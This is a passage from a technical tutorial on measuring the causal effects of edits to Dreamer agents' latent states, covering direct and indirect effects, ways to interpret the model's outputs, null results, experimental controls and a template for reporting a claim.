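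Researchers also can't get the indirect effect by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect when the two causes interact, as *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) points out. In this example, subtraction would give 0.09 or 0.25, depending on the chosen z.

According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), controlled effects represent direct manipulation, while natural effects better represent the underlying mechanism. The natural effect is usually the better choice for explaining a trained agent's normal behaviour. It is hard to measure in medicine because it requires observing the same patient with and without the treatment, but a researcher can rerun a Dreamer agent from a saved state with the same random numbers.

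Another option is an interventional effect, which according to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) uses the distribution of the intermediate variable instead of each individual's own value. For z, this means drawing a new sample from the old distribution instead of reusing the old sample. The average is the same either way if separate random numbers determine z and the action.

### What each technique measures

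The table lists the toy results. In every case except the withheld image, the researcher tries to make the agent respond as if the sign pointed left.

| Technique | What it measures | P(go left), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaint the current frame | total effect of the current image, all through z | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| repaint every frame | total effect of the sign, through h and z | 0.12 | 0.88 |
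| set h to +0.5, keep z | direct effect of h | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| set h to +0.5, draw z again | total effect of h | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| set z to +1 | effect of z | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| add 8 to the log-odds of z = +1 | effect of shifting the odds of z | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| withhold the image | effect of replacing the image with the memory's forecast | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| no image: set h to +0.5, keep z | direct effect of h | 0.22 | 0.60 |
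| no image: set h to +0.5, draw z again | total effect of h | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| clamp h at +0.5 instead of −0.5 in imagination | total effect of a lasting memory, without images | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| set h to +0.5 once, measure after eight real images | what remains of the total effect | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Adding a vector to h or z measures the same kind of effect as overwriting the state there. Excluding the withheld image, the changes range from 0.02 to 0.76. These are all correct answers to different questions, so a larger change does not mean that one agent relies more on the sign than another.

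In a live environment, an effect can also pass through the agent's own behaviour. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in rooms where the reward lay behind a door that was sometimes locked, with a key nearby. One agent nearly always took the key when the door was locked but only about half the time when it was open, while the other took it regardless. Both reached the reward in about 98% or 99% of runs, so you couldn't tell them apart by success rate. The researchers then combined the door's effect on taking the key with the key's effect on getting the reward. This indirect effect of the door was 0.23 for the first agent and 0.001 for the second.

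An average effect does not explain a particular turn. Suppose the toy agent has just turned right without an image, and the researcher wants to know whether its memory caused the turn. Rerunning the step with h at +0.5 and the same random numbers changes the action in 72% of such cases. In the other 28%, the agent would have turned right anyway. Unlike the average effect of 0.56, these percentages depend on the sampling method.

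### Four readings of a shift

Even a well-measured effect of h leaves open what in h was responsible. The edit may have changed the agent's belief about the world, meaning the information that the state carries about it. It may instead have changed the expected reward or the memory of the agent's own past actions, or it may simply have disrupted the network. The model's other outputs help to tell these apart:

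| What changed | Decoder | Reward head | Critic | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belief about the world | the edited feature changes, now or later in a rollout | may change close to a reward | may change | rises if the image contradicts the new belief |
| expected reward | may stay the same | changes if the reward is near | changes | may stay the same |
| memory of past actions | the next predicted views fit a different movement | little change | little change | rises when the next real image arrives |
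| nothing meaningful, only disruption | distorted or impossible scenes | unusual values | unusual values | usually rises |

More than one of these readings can be correct. For example, a belief that the sign points left may also raise the expected reward for going left, so a researcher may correctly find both.

The expected-reward reading needs care because the actor reads neither the critic nor the reward head, so a higher value can't itself push the agent left. It can only indicate that the edited state resembles states in which the agent earned more. The critic also gives one value per state, not one per action. If it rises from 3 to 5, turning left may have become better, or the goal may now seem closer whichever way the agent turns. To compare the two turns, the researcher can begin some imagined rollouts with a left turn and others with a right turn, and score each by

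Σ γᵗ pₜ rₜ + γᴴ p_H V(s_H)

where γ is the discount factor, rₜ is the predicted reward, H is the length of the rollout, and V is the critic's value of the last state. The factor pₜ is the probability that the imagined episode is still running at step t, obtained by multiplying the continue head's earlier outputs.

Leaving out pₜ can ruin the comparison. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, ranked trajectories that DreamerV3 imagined in a grid world with deadly lava. Episodes took about 10 steps and rollouts took 15, so 99.7% of the imagined episodes ended before the rollout did. The first scoring rule kept counting the critic's values after the episode ended, in states the model had never trained on. It separated good trajectories from bad ones hardly better than chance, and 10% to 38% of the trajectories it selected for the actor to imitate led into lava.

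A memory of past actions can be mistaken for a memory of the sign because the previous action is an input to h. If the donor run has just begun a left turn, the actor may complete the turn whatever the sign showed. A donor with the same recorded actions avoids this. The researcher can also use four donors, one for each combination of sign direction and route. If the action follows the donor's route and not its sign, a memory of the sign does not explain the action.

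An edit that only disrupts the actor can look like one that worked. In the toy agent with the sign in view, the direct edit raises P(go left) from 0.12 to 0.50, but an actor choosing at random would also give 0.50. Applying the edit where the agent is already undecided separates the two explanations. With h at −0.5 and z at +1, P(go left) is 0.50. Setting h to +0.5 raises it to 0.88, whereas an edit that only randomised the actor would leave it at 0.50. With more than two actions, it also helps to check whether the probability went to the predicted action or spread over all of them.

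### Why agreement is not proof

The belief reading has good support if the decoded image shows a left-pointing sign, the imagined return for going left rises, and the surprise is what one would expect from a changed memory. But these results aren't independent. *DiffDreamer* (2026) describes the decoder, reward head, actor and critic as all working from the same latent state, so an edit to that state reaches all of them. The actor may also respond to a part of the state that the others ignore.

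The outputs can also be wrong together, because the same world model produces them. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) compared DreamerV3's imagined rollouts of a walking robot with rollouts from a physics simulator under a matched policy. The paper's error measure for the body's height and vertical speed was about 180 times as high in the imagined rollouts as in the simulated ones over 16 steps, and about 30 times as high over 64. A rollout that seems to confirm an edit may therefore show a movement that the real robot would never make.

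Stronger evidence comes from testing a prediction that would be false under competing explanations. If the edit gave the agent a memory of the sign, the edit's effect should disappear in mazes where the sign has never predicted the reward, whereas a general tendency to turn left would remain.

### When the action moves but the decoded image does not

An edit may change the action but not the decoded image, which is normal if the edited information concerns something out of view. At a junction far past the sign, an accurate decoder produces the same image of the corridor whichever way the sign pointed, even though the action may depend on the sign's direction. To check what the state stores about the sign, the researcher can use the model to simulate walking back to it and decode the image there.

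The information may also concern something the decoder draws badly, such as a small ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 optimises its policy on sequences of latent states, not on pixels. The actor can therefore learn to use a difference that never appears in the decoded image. A probe trained on unedited runs can test for this difference without the decoder.

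If neither the probe's output nor the imagined return changes, disruption becomes a more likely explanation for the new action, though the edit may still have changed a real feature that nobody probed. Random edits are then a more informative test. If they change the action as much as the intended edit did, there is no reason to attribute the change to the sign.

### The world model can know what the actor does not use

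The reverse can also happen, where the model's outputs show that information is present but the actor doesn't act on it. In the main experiment, Nijjer trained version 3 on four grid-world tasks in sequence, using three random seeds and keeping all earlier experience available for replay. An agent counted as retaining a task if its average return on that task at the end was at least 0.6.

All three agents failed to retain the same one of the four tasks, a navigation task called SimpleCrossing, where their final returns were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Their returns on the other three tasks stayed between about 0.79 and 0.96. Nijjer then compared the networks with earlier copies to find out what had been lost on SimpleCrossing.

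The reward head still distinguished successful steps from steps without reward. The gap between its average predictions for the two was 99%, 106% and 101% of what it had been just after the agent learned the task. This also held on the failing actor's own episodes, which matters because old successes in the replay data might have been easier to detect. Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget. The continue head also still detected the ends of episodes.

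The critic's average value on states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer counts as retained knowledge. This is less convincing because a critic should estimate the return the current actor will earn. If its value rises on a task where the actor is getting worse, the critic may have become too optimistic.

Nijjer next froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. In one of them, the return reached 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38. In the other method, the actor imitated the highest-scoring quarter of its own imagined trajectories. This succeeded every time, without any new experience of the environment:

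| Run | Return before imitation | Return after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The frozen model must have contained enough information for an actor to learn the task. But two of the actors began this test above the 0.6 mark, so the method improved a skill they partly had rather than restoring one they had lost.

The study also shows that a world model can keep information while the numbers that represent it change. When Nijjer froze a competent actor and continued to train the world model, the actor's return on the old task fell to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.07. A vector computed from one checkpoint may fail on a later one for the same reason.

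The experiments show that an accurate reward head, or a successful probe, is no evidence that the actor uses the same information. They can't show how much an edit would change an actor's choices, because Nijjer did not edit h or z. They also used a small model in simple grid worlds, with one task order for each sequence length.

### When nothing shifts

If the actor's choice does not shift after an edit, the actor may not use the edited information, but researchers need to exclude other causes first. The encoder may have failed to register a repainted sign, the edit may have faded before the junction, or a second copy of the memory may have survived. The actor's original choice may also have been so close to certain that no edit of this size could change it.

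Effects by different routes can also cancel. Suppose the toy actor followed s(h − z) instead of s(2h + z). Without an image, setting h from −0.5 to +0.5 would raise P(go left) from 0.50 to 0.70 if the researcher kept z. If the model drew z again, P(go left) would stay at 0.50, because the new memory makes z = +1 more likely, which makes this actor more likely to go right. The total effect would be close to zero even though the actor uses its memory.

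Pearl's aspirin example has a counterpart too. An actor might use its memory of the sign only when z indicates that a junction is in view. An edit to h in the middle of a corridor would then have no natural direct effect, but it would have a direct effect if the researcher set z to "junction" in both runs.

A convincing null result includes a second edit that changes the actor's choice at the same moment, such as overwriting z in the toy agent. If that edit also fails, the decision was insensitive to begin with. The null result should also be reported with an interval, because "no significant change" may just mean too few draws. Without an image, 100 independent draws per condition give the toy comparison a 95% interval of about ±0.05, and 1,000 draws narrow it to about ±0.015. A researcher can then state how large an effect the experiment would have missed.

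### Editing the actor's own activations

A researcher could also edit a hidden layer of the actor and leave h and z unchanged. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Latent Activation Editing*, using a policy that flies groups of small drones. The policy has no world model, so all of its activations belong to the network that chooses the actions.

1. At every step, a classifier checks an internal activation for signs of an approaching collision.
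2. If it finds them, a small recurrent network takes the last few activations and predicts what the activation would be ten steps further along the path to a crash.
3. The predicted activation replaces the real one, and the unchanged later layers compute the action.

Das and colleagues hypothesised that this would strengthen the policy's perception of risk and make it avoid obstacles earlier. They tested it in 2,600 simulated situations in which the unedited policy had collided at least once:

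| Edit | Collisions | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5,623 | 0 |
| only the part about neighbours and obstacles | 583 | 2,175 |
| the same part and the part about the drone's own motion | 67,951 | 128 |

The last row is disruption. The edit also overwrote information that the policy needed to fly at all.

The fall to 583 collisions is good evidence that the edit changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it works by changing perceived risk. Replacing the activation with a stored one from before an earlier crash also reduced collisions, to 2,678, which fits the hypothesis. But the published comparisons don't include random edits of the same size, and the success rate rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. With eight drones per run and so few collisions, a success rate of 0.64 implies that at least 30% of the drones neither crashed nor reached their goal, so some of the drop in collisions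 may have come from drones holding back.

In Dreamer, an edit inside the actor would leave h, z, the decoded image and the predicted reward unchanged at that step. The edit could show how the actor turns a state into an action, but none of the model's other outputs could help to interpret it. Editing the actor is more useful after an edit to h has shifted the actor's choice. Copying a full hidden layer of the actor from the edited run into the unedited one must reproduce the whole shift, and copying parts of the layer can show where in the actor the shift arises.

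### Minimum controls

Before comparing edits, the researcher should copy a run's own h back into the same run and confirm that nothing changes. Nijjer's experience shows why this simple check is worthwhile. An RSSM stores each state with the action that led to it, but imitation needs the action chosen from that state. An early program for imitating real episodes used the stored pairs as they were. The mistake came to light because the agent lost skills while imitating its own successes, which should have preserved them.

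The experiment itself needs at least these controls:

| Control | For the memory of the sign | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| random edits of equal size | add random vectors to h | any push of this size moves the actor |
| matched donors | copy h from runs with the same maze and actions, one with each sign direction | the donor's route or position caused the shift |
| an irrelevant feature | repaint the walls in every frame and copy the resulting h | any change of memory moves the actor |
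| a range of sizes | use a quarter, half and all of the edit, then reverse it | the shift appears only when the state breaks down |
| repeated draws | average over many draws of z | the shift is chance |

If the intended edit moves the actor more than each of 99 random edits, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. But random edits are an easy control to beat. In a memory of 1,000 numbers, a random vector has on average only a thousandth of its squared length along any one direction, so it may miss everything that affects the actor. Editing the irrelevant feature is a harder test, because it changes the memory in a way that the network normally produces. That edit may be smaller than the intended one. Scaling both to the same size, as Yao and colleagues did with their reference patch, shows whether a weaker effect is due to the edit's direction or just its size.

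Reversing the edit helps show whether it changed a real memory of the sign or only damaged the agent's internal state. Damage tends to have the same effect in both directions, but editing a real memory should move the action left in one case and right in the other.

### How to report one claim

This example reports the toy edit without an image. It uses the toy agent's exact probabilities in place of the averages and intervals that a report on a trained agent would need.

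| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The memory of the sign's direction affects whether the agent goes left when the sign is out of view. |
| Moment | At the junction, with a blank image. |
| Edit | Set h from −0.5 to +0.5 once, before the draw of z. |
| Source of the new value | A run with the same actions and a left-pointing sign in every earlier frame. |
| Baseline | P(go left) = 0.22, also without an image. |
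| Total effect | +0.56, drawing z again. |
| Direct effect | +0.38, keeping the old z. |
| Other edit sizes | With z drawn again, P(go left) is 0.07 at h = −1 and 0.50 at h = 0. |
| Matched donor with a right-pointing sign | No change. |
| Random and irrelevant edits | Impossible with a one-number memory, but necessary for a trained agent. |
| Other outputs | The forecast of z = +1 rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Surprise is zero before and after. |
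| Readings still open | None in the toy agent, whose memory holds only the sign. In a trained agent, expected reward and disruption until the controls exclude them. |
| Conclusion | At this junction, the memory of the sign affects the action, mostly by the direct route. |

The conclusion covers a single junction. To claim that the agent generally relies on its memory of signs, the researcher would have to choose many junctions before seeing any results and repeat the measurements at each one.
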